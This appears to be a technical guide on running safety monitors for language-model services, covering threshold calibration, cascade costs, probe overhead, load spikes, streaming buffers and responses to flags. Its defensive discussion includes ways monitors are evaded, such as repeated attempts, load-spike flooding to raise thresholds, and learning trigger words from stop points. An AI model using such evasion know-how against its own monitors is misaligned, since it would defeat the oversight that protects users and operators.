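A calibrated bound applies only to traffic like the calibration set. According to Bista and colleagues, if harmless traffic changes, the limit on the false-alarm rate rises in the worst case from α to α + ε, where ε is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event. If α is 0.05% and ε is 1%, the new limit is 1.05%, or 21 times as high. In the hypothetical service, the guaranteed maximum would rise from about 500 false alarms a day to about 10,500.

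In practice, a threshold can flag less or more than intended. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their first-generation system and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and both refused a smaller share of production traffic, which happened to differ from WildChat in a favourable way. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* set thresholds to give at most 10% false alarms on an agent benchmark, but the rate on the benchmark's test cases was 18.7% to 20%.

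Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found a larger failure in a detector that looks for instructions spreading from one email agent to another. He set a threshold for each of two models using 192 legitimate replies, aiming for a false positive rate below 2%. The thresholds produced no false alarms on those replies, but on 192 replies to differently worded requests they produced 15 for one model and 69 for the other. The detector measured how closely a reply copied earlier text, and many of the new requests legitimately asked for copying. The stricter threshold also caught only 1 of the 19 replies that spread an instruction, compared with 11 at the default setting.

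An operator should therefore recalibrate when the product, the users or the monitored model changes. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the updated classifier and then scoring a fresh set of harmless examples. Other methods adjust the threshold continuously. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses one of these, conformal decision theory, which controls the long-run error rate without assumptions about the distribution. But such methods use the monitor's past errors to make each adjustment, so they need a steady supply of labels, which live traffic does not provide by itself.

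### When attackers adapt

When attacks change, a bound on misses no longer holds, but a bound on false alarms still does, because it concerns only harmless exchanges. Attackers look for inputs the monitor misses, so their next attempts are not exchangeable with the harmful examples in the calibration set. For example, a monitor that caught 29 out of 29 old attacks may miss every variant of a new one.

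Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a monitor catches 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Recall per exchange therefore overstates the protection against a persistent attacker, unless the operator acts on accounts that trigger repeated flags.

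## Keeping within an overhead budget

The cost of a cascade depends mainly on how often it calls its second stage. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂ and the escalation rate is f, the average cost per exchange is

c = c₁ + f × c₂

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this formula and count only harmless traffic in f, because they assume harmful traffic is negligible. In the invented service, escalating all 100 harmful exchanges would add 0.01 percentage points to the escalation rate.

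An operator with a fixed budget B can solve the formula for the escalation rate it can afford:

f = (B − c₁) / c₂

If the budget is 1% of the main model's computation and the probe uses 0.1%, then 0.9% is left for the classifier. The operator can escalate 3.6% of traffic to a classifier that uses 25% as much computation as the main model, or 10% of traffic to one that uses 9% as much. The larger classifier is worth using only if it catches more harm in its 3.6% of traffic than the smaller one catches in its 10%.

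The formula also explains a result in Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' tests, where the second stage was as large as the main model. The retrained final layer was generally a better first stage than the probe, but the probe did better when the total budget was below 5%. By their illustrative figures, the retrained layer adds 4.25% overhead, so a 5% budget leaves enough to escalate only 0.75% of traffic, compared with 4.9% with the probe.

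Strictly, f should be the share of tokens escalated, rather than the share of exchanges. Long exchanges give the probe more chances to escalate, and the classifier uses more compute to read them. If escalated exchanges are twice as long as average, escalating 5.5% of exchanges takes as much classifier compute as escalating 11% at average length.

### The savings in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues give the relative computing cost of four systems.

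| System | Relative cost | Runs on every exchange | Runs on escalated exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | Prompt classifier and reply classifier | Nothing |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | Exchange classifier | Nothing |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | Small classifier | Larger classifier, on about 10% |
| Production system | 3.5 | Probe | Larger classifier, on about 5.5% |

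The figure of 3.5 is relative to the researchers' own build of the first-generation system, which is set at 100. It means that the production system uses 3.5% of that build's compute, not 3.5% of the compute used to run Claude. When Sharma and colleagues published the original system in 2025, its overhead was about 23%. If the researchers' build had the same overhead, the production system would have an overhead of about 0.8%. Anthropic puts it at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

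The formula reproduces the two main savings. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses about a third of a unit, and the cascade of text classifiers uses 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, as the paper reports. A probe uses almost no compute, so the production system uses about 0.055 units, which is 7.9 times less than the cascade. The paper reports a saving of roughly eight times. Nearly nine tenths of the saving comes from removing the small classifier, and the rest comes from escalating fewer exchanges.

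This is a weak test, because the researchers may have calculated their figures with the same formula. They also write that the new larger classifier alone uses a third as much compute as the old exchange classifier. The cascade should then use 6.9 times less compute than the old classifier, but they report 5.4 times less. Rounding or a fixed overhead outside the formula may explain the gap.

The total compute reduction of about 40 times includes this change of classifier. Based on the reported figures, the old classifier uses about 2.3 times as much compute as the newer one, and running the newer one on only 5.5% of traffic reduces compute by a further factor of 18. An operator that already uses an efficient classifier should expect only the second reduction.

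The conference abstract by Cunningham and colleagues gives only the 5.4-fold saving because it describes the cascade of two text classifiers and was written when the researchers were still exploring probes.

### Operations per token

A linear probe needs about two operations per activation, a multiplication and an addition. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, not counting the operations that increase with the length of the text.

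Cunningham and colleagues compare the computation needed for a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B with that for a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so the probe needs about 667,000 operations per token. The 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, which is 12,000 times as many. The paper mistakenly uses 46 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives 377,000 operations for the probe and a ratio of 21,000, but the probe needs far less computation than the classifier in both calculations.

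The main model needs about 54 billion operations per token. The probe adds about 0.001% to that. The classifier would add 15% if it read all traffic, but about 0.8% if it read only 5.5% of it.

Measured times are much less favourable to the probe. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) timed an all-layer linear probe on six models, including the step of reading the activations. The probe read 59,392 numbers and took 0.38 milliseconds on the smallest model, and read 663,552 and took 0.69 milliseconds on the largest. The time less than doubled while the arithmetic grew elevenfold, so most of it is probably fixed overhead. That study ran its probe once per prompt, where the delay hardly matters. If the invented service waited that long at every 20-millisecond token, the overhead would be about 2% to 3.5%.

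### Memory, data movement and slow requests

Serving software may not provide the activations a probe needs. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) had to run each finished exchange through a second copy of the model, because the serving engine vLLM gave access only to the last layer's activations at the time. An operator that did this in production would lose most of the probe's advantage.

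Exporting activations to a probe that runs elsewhere also adds a lot of overhead. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model took up 24 megabytes for 96 tokens. At that rate, the invented service would export about 130 terabytes a day. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that saving activations during generation slowed it substantially. The probe should therefore run inside the serving engine and export only its scores, which would total about 2 gigabytes a day at four bytes a token.

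In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) measured the overhead of running probes inside vLLM. They used Gemma 2 9B on a single Nvidia A100 and ran up to 1,000 probes at once. Storing the activations of all 42 layers reduced throughput by 7.2% before any probe read them. Adding 1,000 linear probes that read the activations at the last token raised the loss to 7.7%, so storage caused almost all of it.

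The alternative is to score each layer's activations as the layer runs, then discard them. The next table compares this with other designs, all of which read every layer and combine information across tokens. The cache in the third column holds the model's attention data for text it has already processed. When probes use memory, less remains for this cache, so the machine can serve fewer or shorter requests at once.

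| 1,000 probes of this type | Throughput kept | Cache capacity kept | Rise in 99th-percentile time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, activations stored first | 85.1% | 76.5% | Not measured |
| Linear, scored layer by layer | 95.8% | 99.3% | 8.4% |
| Small neural network | 81.3% | 68.5% | 23.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.1% | 72.2% | 95.5% |
| GateWatch | 97.1% | 99.8% | 5.5% |

A sparse autoencoder converts activations into a much larger set of features, few of which are active at a time. GateWatch applies short logical rules to a handful of these features. It had the lowest overhead of the designs here but was less accurate than the best probes on raw activations, averaging 80.5% to their 83.8% over 24 classification tasks.

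The last column shows the effect on the slowest requests, at a load of eight requests a second. Average throughput can hide this effect. The sparse autoencoder reduced throughput by a third but nearly doubled the 99th-percentile time. An operator should set a limit for slow requests as well as for the average.

*SingProbe Technical Report* measured the latency added by one small probe that reads three layers of a 124-billion-parameter model. The probe increased the median time between tokens by less than 0.5% with 1 to 32 requests running at once. Running it on the prompt as well increased the time to first token by about 1% to 2%. Reading more than three layers barely improved detection in those tests, although Cunningham and colleagues got their best results from reading every layer. An operator with a tight budget can start with three layers and add more only if they improve recall on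 its own data.

Memory is also the main overhead that the cascade formula leaves out. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared probes on a 3-billion-parameter model with separate guard models that screened its prompts. Peak memory was 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes with probes and 8.0 to 22.8 gigabytes with a guard model. A second-stage classifier has to stay in memory even when idle. The hypothetical service would escalate about 0.64 exchanges a second, too few for the large batches needed to use the chips efficiently. A small operator may therefore save less than the formula predicts, unless several services share one classifier.

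The same approach can save computation within a single reply. A medical version of SingProbe uses a probe to trigger a second copy of the model, which was trained to imitate medical errors. The system then steers the reply away from that copy's choices. Running both copies throughout raised the average time per request from 37.3 to 60.9 seconds. Running the second copy for at most 64 tokens reduced this to an estimated 39.2 seconds. With that limit, the intervention mitigated 24.3% of the erroneous replies, compared with 25.0% without it.

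### Holding overhead to a target

The cascade formula gives an average, but traffic varies from minute to minute. *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead* (Huang, Seyster and colleagues, 2012) describes a method from runtime verification for keeping overhead near a chosen level as conditions change. A feedback controller attached to the monitor measures how much time monitoring has taken, switches monitoring off when the total exceeds the target, and switches it on again when there is room under the target.

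The controller has two versions. The global controller has a single switch for all monitoring. It keeps a running total of monitoring time and checks it whenever the program calls a function. If the total is over the target, the program runs a copy of the function that contains no monitoring code.

The other version is called a cascade controller, although it has nothing to do with a cascade of classifiers. Each monitored object has its own secondary controller, which pauses monitoring of that object after each event. The pause is

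d = p/m − (τ + p)

where p is the time spent processing the event, m is the object's permitted share of running time, and τ is how long the monitor waited for the event. If processing took 1 millisecond, the wait was 4 and the permitted share is 10%, the pause is 10 − 5 = 5 milliseconds. The whole cycle then lasts 10 milliseconds, of which monitoring took one. A primary controller sets the permitted shares and periodically raises them if some objects leave theirs unused.

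Huang and colleagues tested both versions on a tool that records the smallest and largest value each integer variable takes. Monitoring every update in a file-compression program added about 120% to its running time. With an overhead target of 10%, the ranges the tool found typically averaged at least 90% of the true ranges. Even with a target of zero, their two monitoring tools added 1% to 4%, because the controller and the unused monitoring code still took time to run.

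Partial monitoring is likely to be less accurate for language models than for program variables. A variable's successive values are often close together, so skipping an update usually loses little. But a harmful passage may occur only once, and a monitor that skips that part of the output will miss it.

The experiments also show that a single switch can miss rare events. Three variables in the compression program each changed 10 to 100 times, during periods of heavy activity. The global controller had switched monitoring off for most of those periods, and its accuracy on the three variables was zero. The cascade controller was more accurate on rarely updated variables and less accurate on the most frequently updated ones.

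### Estimating what happened in a gap

When a controller switches monitoring off, it leaves a gap in the trace. Suppose a rule requires every request to get an answer, and the monitor recorded a request just before a gap. The answer may have come during the gap, so the monitor can't determine whether the request is still open.

*Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) describes ways to estimate the probability that a program has broken a rule. These methods first learn a hidden Markov model from complete traces. The model represents the program as a set of unseen states, with fixed probabilities of moving between them and of producing each event. During a gap in the observed events, the monitor uses these probabilities to update its estimate of the program's state.

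For example, the short version of the bank's rule forbids any transfer before the customer confirms, and a single confirmation satisfies it. Suppose the monitor misses three events before it has seen a confirmation, and each has a 10% chance of being the confirmation and a 1% chance of being an unauthorised transfer. After the gap, the rule has a 70% chance of still being undecided, a 27% chance of having been satisfied by the customer confirming, and a 3% chance of having been broken by the assistant.

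The exact calculation often cost more than ten times as much as monitoring the events themselves, which defeats the purpose of skipping them. Bartocci and Grosu describe three remedies:

- Precomputed tables make each update fast, but they can take a lot of memory and require the operator to know the likely gap lengths in advance.
- Particle filtering tracks a limited number of simulated states instead of every probability. More particles give a better estimate and cost more.
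- "Peek events" are cheap observations of part of the program's state at the end of a gap. The bank could look in the account's transfer log to see whether any money had moved.

### A load spike in the invented service

Suppose traffic in the invented service triples for an hour, from 11.6 to 34.7 exchanges a second. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, the classifier receives 1.9 exchanges a second instead of 0.64, but the operator's machines can handle only 1.0.

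If the limit is money and the operator can rent more machines, the spike is a minor problem because it adds about 4,600 escalations to the day's usual 55,000, or 8%. If the number of machines is fixed, the operator has to reduce monitoring somewhere.

It is better to leave the probe on and raise the escalation threshold until the classifier can keep up. Switching off the probe would barely reduce the cascade's overhead, since the classifier accounts for nearly all of it. Some of the probe's own overhead might also remain, as happened in Huang and colleagues' tests with a target of zero. The operator would lose the scores that show which exchanges most need checking, and the probe's moving average would have a gap in every reply then in progress.

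The cascade's recall can't exceed the share of harmful exchanges that reach the classifier, and rationing lowers that share. The table shows estimates of this share from the bell-curve model used in the discussion of combined monitors. It compares escalating the highest-scoring exchanges with picking at random from those above the usual threshold.

| Traffic | Share the classifier can read | Ceiling, highest scores | Ceiling, random choice |
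|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.5% (all escalated cases) | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 3 times normal | 2.9% | 95.6% | 51% |
| 10 times normal | 0.86% | 89% | 15% |
| 30 times normal | 0.29% | 80% | 5% |

About 12 or 13 harmful exchanges would arrive during the tripled hour. Rationing by score would keep about 0.3 more of them than usual from reaching the classifier, while random rationing would keep out about six more. The actual loss depends on how well the probe separates harmful from harmless exchanges at high scores, so the operator should calculate it from its own labelled attacks. Rationing doesn't increase false alarms if the service lets unescalated replies continue, because fewer exchanges can end in a refusal.

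Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a cascade with a very high escalation threshold can do worse than its first stage alone. In their setup, the classifier makes the final decision, so it can cancel the probe's flags but never add any. During a severe spike, the operator can count the probe's score in the final decision, or let the probe stop the few highest-scoring replies by itself, accepting some more false alarms.

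An attacker could also cause a spike deliberately by sending many harmless exchanges that the probe scores highly. The threshold would rise, and a real attack with a slightly lower score would not reach the classifier. One defence, suggested by Huang and colleagues' secondary controllers, is to reserve part of the classifier's capacity for each policy, limit how much any one account can use, and release whatever goes unused. Without such reserves, a surge of suspected spam could take capacity from the weapons policy.

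The controller has to measure the load often enough to stay within its target. Huang and colleagues found that a clock with 10 updates a second was too coarse for their programs, because most monitoring operations appeared to take no time and the controller exceeded its target. The load on a language-model service changes more slowly, but one update a minute would still be too few. In the hour when the load triples, about 55 exchanges would be waiting by the end of the first minute, and the classifier would need almost another minute to check them. Replies last 10 seconds, so many verdicts would arrive after the reply had ended.

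For exchanges the classifier doesn't check, the probe's score serves the same purpose as a peek event. If the probe's probabilities are accurate at the service's actual rate of harm, their sum over these exchanges estimates how many harmful ones got through. The operator can also run the classifier on them later. The hour of tripled traffic leaves about 3,300 unchecked exchanges that the usual threshold would have escalated. Once traffic returns to normal, the classifier's spare capacity is enough to check them in about two and a half hours. That is too late to stop the replies, but the operator can still count the misses and act on the accounts responsible.

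## Interrupting a reply in time

A monitor's verdict prevents harm only if the service can still act on it. If the user has already received 300 tokens when the monitor flags a reply, the service can withhold the rest but can't take back those 300. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, distinguishes three kinds of monitoring. In runtime verification, the monitor only reports a violation. In runtime adaptation, it tries to limit the damage afterwards, and in runtime enforcement, it corrects the behaviour before the violation happens. An operator who wants to block harmful replies needs enforcement, and what a monitor can enforce depends on what it can do to the output.

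### Monitors that can only halt

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors whose only power is to halt a program that is about to break a rule. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, the rules whose violations no continuation can repair. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The monitor observes a single execution, so the rule has to be one that each execution obeys or breaks by itself.
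2. The monitor has no information about the future, and the program might end at any moment. It therefore can't let an unacceptable prefix pass in the hope that later events will repair it. Since it has to halt at every such prefix, no acceptable execution may contain one.
3. The monitor has to halt after a finite number of events, so every execution that breaks the rule must contain an unacceptable prefix.

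Together these conditions amount to the definition of a safety property.

Halting a program still cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation cannot be undone, but halting the program cannot prevent one, since time keeps passing. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, halting does prevent a violation, although the user still doesn't get the resource. Basin (2012) refined the theory by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Similarly, a bank cannot ensure that every customer has an answer within 30 seconds by cutting off replies.

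### The two duties of an enforcer

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, require an enforcer to be sound and transparent. It is sound if its output always obeys the policy. It is transparent if, whenever the program's behaviour already obeys the policy, it leaves that behaviour unchanged or replaces it with something equivalent. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since an enforcer can be sound by showing the user nothing, where silence is acceptable, or transparent by passing everything through.

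A sound enforcer lets no violation through, whereas a sound monitor raises no false alarms. For an enforcer, false alarms are failures of transparency. A learned monitor used for enforcement is neither perfectly sound nor perfectly transparent, so its recall shows how close it comes to soundness and its false positive rate how close it comes to transparency.

Transparency concerns what the user receives, not when it arrives. Ligatti and colleagues mention but do not adopt a stricter standard, under which the enforcer must accept each action as soon as the program produces it. By their definition, a service that delays every token by half a second but changes none of them is fully transparent.

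### Suppressing and inserting

Ligatti and colleagues model a halting monitor as a truncation automaton, which either accepts an action or halts the program. Their edit automaton can also suppress an action, so that nothing outside the system receives it, and insert an action of its own. It can therefore hold back a doubtful sequence of actions and release it later if it proves acceptable.

Suppose the bank's assistant must not reveal any part of a ten-digit account number. A truncation automaton that halts at the tenth digit has already let nine through. An edit automaton can suppress digits from the first one. When the reply contains "your balance is 2450 pounds", the automaton holds the four digits until it reaches the space, then inserts them. If ten digits arrive in a row, it discards them. Ordinary words pass without delay, and a short number is delayed only until the next character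 arrives.

The digits "2450" are not acceptable while more digits might follow, but a space makes them acceptable. No safety property works like this, because under a safety property an unacceptable prefix stays unacceptable. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce a larger class, the renewal properties. Under a renewal property, an infinite execution is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are. Such an execution keeps returning to an acceptable point, and each time the automaton can release what it has held. (The rule must also be computable and must accept an execution in which nothing happens.)

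The class includes every safety property, as well as rules that a transaction may violate halfway through but satisfy by the end. It does not include the rule "every opened resource must eventually be closed", because a program that always opens the next resource before closing the previous one can obey this rule without ever reaching a moment when nothing is open.

Every property of executions that end is a renewal property. Since replies end, an edit automaton could enforce any rule that a program can decide on a finished reply, as long as sending nothing is acceptable. It could even enforce the rule that a reply must be balanced as a whole, if a program could judge balance reliably, but it would have to hold back the entire reply until it was finished.

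A hold-back buffer lets a streaming guard do some of this editing, but only on text still in the buffer. For example, a rule might require the reply to correct any myth within 50 tokens. If the buffer has room for the myth and the next 50 tokens, the service can hold the myth until the correction arrives and then release both. If no correction arrives, it can end the reply just before the myth. With a 26-token buffer, the user receives the myth before the 50-token deadline. If the deadline then passes without a correction, halting would leave the myth uncorrected, so the service would have to insert a correction itself.

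*Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement*, by Shankar, Rollet and colleagues, describes what an enforcer can do when its buffer is full. The enforcer discards as few events as possible, choosing ones whose removal does not affect whether later sequences satisfy the rule. It then reports that it is in a "degraded" mode and stays there. This may suit a stream of network requests, but deleting words from the middle of a paragraph could reverse its meaning. A text service with a full buffer has to release unchecked text, pause the reply or end it.

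### The latency budget

To choose a buffer length, an operator has to estimate how many harmful tokens the service would send before the monitor's verdict takes effect. Three delays follow the first harmful token:

- **Evidence, e:** the number of harmful tokens the monitor needs before its score crosses the threshold.
- **Batch wait, w:** the number of further tokens the model writes before the current batch is full and the monitor can start.
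- **Verdict time, v:** how long the monitor takes to run. Dividing it by t, the time per token, gives the number of tokens the model writes in the meantime.

A buffer of b tokens absorbs some or all of the total:

leaked tokens = max(0, e + w + v/t − b)

Suppose the monitor needs 16 tokens of evidence and takes 200 milliseconds to return a verdict, with no batch wait. In the invented service, the leak without a buffer is 16 + 0 + 200/20 = 26 tokens. A 26-token buffer prevents the leak but delays the first words by 26 × 20 = 520 milliseconds. The end of the reply is only 200 milliseconds late, because the service can release the rest of the buffer as soon as the last verdict arrives.

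The next table compares other designs. The batch wait is for the worst case, when the evidence is complete at the first token of a new batch.

| Monitor | Evidence | Batch wait | Verdict time, in tokens | Leak without a buffer | First-word delay that prevents the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output monitor, every token | 16 | 0 | 10 | 26 | 0.52 s |
| Output monitor, batches of 10 | 16 | 9 | 10 | 35 | 0.70 s |
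| Output monitor, batches of 50 | 16 | 49 | 10 | 75 | 1.50 s |
| Probe | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.18 s |

Checking a reply at every token avoids the wait for a batch to fill but takes a lot of computing. If each check takes 200 milliseconds, ten are always running for each reply, or about 1,160 across the 116 replies in progress. Checking every ten tokens reduces this to one running check per reply and adds at most 0.18 seconds to the delay.

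The delay needed to prevent any leak is (e + w)t + v, so a faster model needs a shorter delay. But its buffer has to hold more tokens, because the model writes more during each check. At 10 milliseconds a token, the first monitor in the table would leak 36 tokens instead of 26, and a 36-token buffer would delay the first words by 0.36 seconds.

The number of tokens a monitor needs as evidence also varies between replies. If the median is 16, a 26-token buffer will let some harmful text through in up to half of the harmful replies that the monitor catches. It is safer to measure the delay on test replies marked with where the harm begins, then choose a buffer that covers perhaps 95% of them. Monitors that accumulate evidence slowly need long buffers. The sequential test in the earlier example took about 90 tokens to reach its threshold, so with a 200-millisecond verdict it would need a 100-token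 buffer, which delays the reply by 2 seconds. A buffer of any length fails if the harmful passage is too short to supply the evidence the monitor needs.

### Where a probe saves time

The table assumes that the probe needs eight harmful tokens of evidence and one generation step to return its verdict, as in the earlier example with a 16-token window. If the probe detects where the reply is heading, so that its scores begin to rise four tokens before the first harmful one, the leak falls from nine tokens to five.

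A cascade that waits for the output monitor's verdict loses most of this head start. The service can preserve the head start by pausing the display when the probe escalates, while the model continues writing to the buffer. With the table's figures, the pause begins nine tokens after the harm does. The output monitor has its 16 tokens of evidence seven tokens later and gives its verdict ten tokens after that, so the pause lasts 17 tokens, or 340 milliseconds. If the output monitor finds nothing wrong, the service releases the held text all at once.

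A permanent buffer of nine tokens would then be enough to prevent the leak, provided the probe escalates the exchange. Every user would wait 180 milliseconds for the first words instead of 520. Only escalated exchanges would have the additional pause, and many readers would be too far behind the text to notice it.

### Waiting for each verdict or checking in parallel

Suppose the hypothetical service paused the model after every ten tokens and waited 200 milliseconds for the monitor's result. A 500-token reply would need 50 checks, which would add 10 seconds, doubling the time the reply takes. If the model keeps writing during each check, only the last check adds to the total time.

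*A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) describes several arrangements between these two. In one, only the component that produced the event pauses. In another, the system runs freely between set checkpoints, where it waits for the monitor. In a third, the system waits only for events that could complete a violation. In the paper's example, a user must log in before making a transaction. Only a transaction can break this rule, so the component waits for the monitor's verdict on transactions but not on logins.

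This last arrangement suits an assistant that both writes text and uses tools. The service can hold text in a buffer and discard it if necessary, but it can't do the same with a payment. Ligatti and colleagues point out that an enforcer can't pretend to send an email, see how the program uses the answer and then undo the sending, because the answer has to come from outside. Payments, emails, file deletions and public posts should therefore wait for a verdict that covers everything up to and including the tool call, and a wait of 200 milliseconds matters little for a bank transfer.

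Tool calls that only read data can often run while the monitor works. A web search may have to wait, because it sends its query to someone else's server and the query might contain a customer's private details.

A monitor can block a tool call, such as the bank's unconfirmed transfer, without ending the conversation. In *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018) prove that monitors that can only suppress events can enforce the safety rules of the logic they study.

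Commercial services can scan text before sending it (synchronous mode) or while sending it (asynchronous mode). AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both modes for Amazon Bedrock, its platform for running models. The default, synchronous mode buffers one or more pieces of the reply and scans them before sending them on, which adds some delay. Microsoft also buffers replies by default and offers an asynchronous filter with no buffer. If that filter finds a violation, its signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, and the stream stops.

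At four characters per token, 1,000 characters is about 250 tokens, which takes 5 seconds in the hypothetical service. A reply of 41 tokens, the median in the Azure trace, could finish before the signal arrived. The asynchronous filter is therefore suitable when it is acceptable for a user to see a bad reply briefly, as with rude language, but not when the information itself is dangerous.

### SentGuard's one-sentence buffer

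*SentGuard* combines a buffer with parallel checks. The service collects tokens in the buffer until a sentence ends and shows the sentence only after the monitor has passed it. While the monitor checks it, the main model writes the next sentence into the buffer, so the display runs about one sentence behind the model.

The researchers estimated the added time by replaying replies that averaged 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds. Checking in parallel added 36 milliseconds when the model wrote up to 160 tokens a second, because each check finished before the next piece was ready. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a ten-token piece in 31 milliseconds, so the checks fell behind and the added time rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

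These figures measure how much later the reply ends and leave out the wait for the first sentence. In the invented service, a ten-token opening would appear about 0.2 seconds late and a 40-token opening about 0.8 seconds late. The simulation used an average time per check, so it also doesn't show what happens when some checks are slow or have to queue.

Across five datasets, SentGuard flagged an average of 80% of unsafe replies at the first sentence and 90.5% by the second. When it flags a reply only at the second sentence, the user may already have received the first. This does no harm if the unsafe content began in the second sentence, but the detection rates don't show how often that happens, because they count from the start of the reply rather than the start of the harm. The monitor also flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point, with rates ranging from 4.5% to 15.2% across datasets.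 In the hypothetical service, 7.41% would mean about 74,000 mistaken interruptions a day.

The reason to interrupt a reply early is to keep unsafe text from the user. For most services, saving tokens is a minor benefit. With SentGuard, stopping early saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe reply, depending on the dataset. On the dataset with the largest saving, it needed less than 5% of the reply to reach a decision. Even if the invented service saved 451 tokens on each of its 100 harmful replies, it would save about 45,000 of the 500 million tokens it writes each day, while running about 50 million sentence checks.

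### An exact guarantee for text patterns

An operator using fixed text patterns can prove exactly which piece of text the service will withhold, whereas with a learned monitor it can only estimate how much will leak. Frost (2026) proves this in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* for rules that each consist of two patterns. A rule applies once both patterns have appeared anywhere in the reply, and the service must then withhold the chunk that completed the pair.

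Searching the whole reply again whenever a chunk arrives is simple, but the work grows roughly with the square of the reply's length. Frost's monitor reads each character once and records its progress through each pattern. The next chunk can invalidate a match at the end of the text. For example, a pattern for the whole word "shape" matches text ending in "shape", but no longer matches if the next chunk begins with "s". The monitor therefore stores permanent matches and recomputes provisional ones at the end of every chunk.

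Frost first proves, character by character, that the stored state always gives the same answer as a fresh search of everything received so far. The two methods therefore agree on every pattern and every pair. They also check the rules in the same order, so a chunk-by-chunk comparison shows that they must withhold the same chunk. He also compared the methods on 101,653 ways of dividing test texts, using versions of the monitor in two programming languages, and found no disagreement.

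The fast method matches the slow one for any given division into chunks, but the outcome of both can depend on that division. For example, a rule might require the whole words "color" and "shape", and a reply might contain "color shapes". If the last word arrives in one piece, the rule does not apply. If it arrives as "shape" and then "s", both methods withhold "shape" before the "s" rules out a match. Waiting for one more character would avoid this false alarm but require a very short buffer.

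Frost's monitor was faster than repeated searching when chunks were small, but slower when they were large. On a text of 16,384 characters in chunks of eight, the monitor took 38 milliseconds and repeated searching took 770. With chunks of 512, the monitor took 29 milliseconds and repeated searching took 12. Eight characters is about two tokens, so the monitor suits services that send text almost token by token.

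Frost, whose company develops the product that uses this monitor, makes no claim about how much harmful text the patterns catch. They miss paraphrases and words in which a letter has been replaced by a lookalike from another alphabet. The monitor also withholds only the chunk that completes a match, after everything before it has already been sent, so the bank would still need to hold back account numbers from their first digit.

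### What to do after a flag

Once a monitor has flagged a reply, the service can respond in several ways.

| Response | Effect on text already sent | Consequence of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the reply | Stays with the user | The user gets part of an answer |
| Retract it | Disappears from the screen | The user loses an answer they were reading |
| Regenerate it | Stays, or disappears if the model starts again | The user waits longer |
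| Switch to another model | Same as for regeneration | The answer may be less capable |
| Send it for review | Stays, and the reply may continue | A reviewer loses some time |

Stopping a reply is simple and needs no further computation. It works best with a buffer, because the service can then end the reply at the last complete sentence the monitor approved. If the service stops at the exact token that triggered the flag, an attacker can learn which words to avoid.

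Stopping a reply partway can also do harm, since someone following first-aid instructions may be worse off with half of them. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) addresses a similar problem in industrial plants, where pumps and valves still need commands when malware has taken over their controller. The enforcer it describes suppresses the bad commands and sends correct ones when the controller fails to. A language-model service can likewise end an interrupted reply with prepared text, such as the number of a poison helpline.

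Retraction is adaptation in Cassar's sense, because the violation has already happened. Like any late verdict, retraction helps only if the user has not yet read or saved the text.

Regeneration gives a legitimate user another chance at an answer, but also gives an attacker another chance at a harmful one. If every draft is harmful and the monitor independently catches 90% of them, allowing one new draft raises the chance that at least one gets through from 10% to 19%, and allowing five new drafts raises it to 47%. The service should therefore limit the number of attempts and change something between them, such as adding the broken rule to the prompt, as one of TRAC's interventions does. The new draft must also be consistent with any text the user keeps, so the model should either continue from the last released token or start again after a retraction.

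Instead of sampling again from the same model, the operator could hand the exchange to one with stricter training or less knowledge of the dangerous subject. If the flag was a mistake, the user would still get an answer, though a somewhat worse one. The second model has to process the prompt before it can write anything, and the operator has to keep it running and monitor its replies too.

Human review is too slow to protect the user in a live exchange, but it can support slower decisions, such as whether to suspend an account. Reviewing 500 flags a day at two minutes each would take about 17 hours. The 10,000 daily false alarms from a probe with a 1% false positive rate would take more than 330 hours, so reviewers should get only the flags that remain after the output monitor has checked them.

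## Testing the monitor before and after launch

Tests on stored examples take hours, a trial on live traffic takes weeks, and a campaign of paid attacks can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It makes sense to run the tests on stored examples first, because a monitor that fails them isn't ready for the others.

### Held-out and shifted data

Held-out data are labelled exchanges that come from the same sources as the training data but were not used to train the monitor or set its threshold. If the monitor does badly on them, the usual cause is wrong labels, poor training or a software error. Near-copies of training examples in the held-out data can make the monitor look better than it is. If one template produced 50 phishing requests and 40 went into the training set, the monitor may recognise the other 10 by their wording. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, therefore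 kept examples that shared a template on the same side of the split between training and held-out data.

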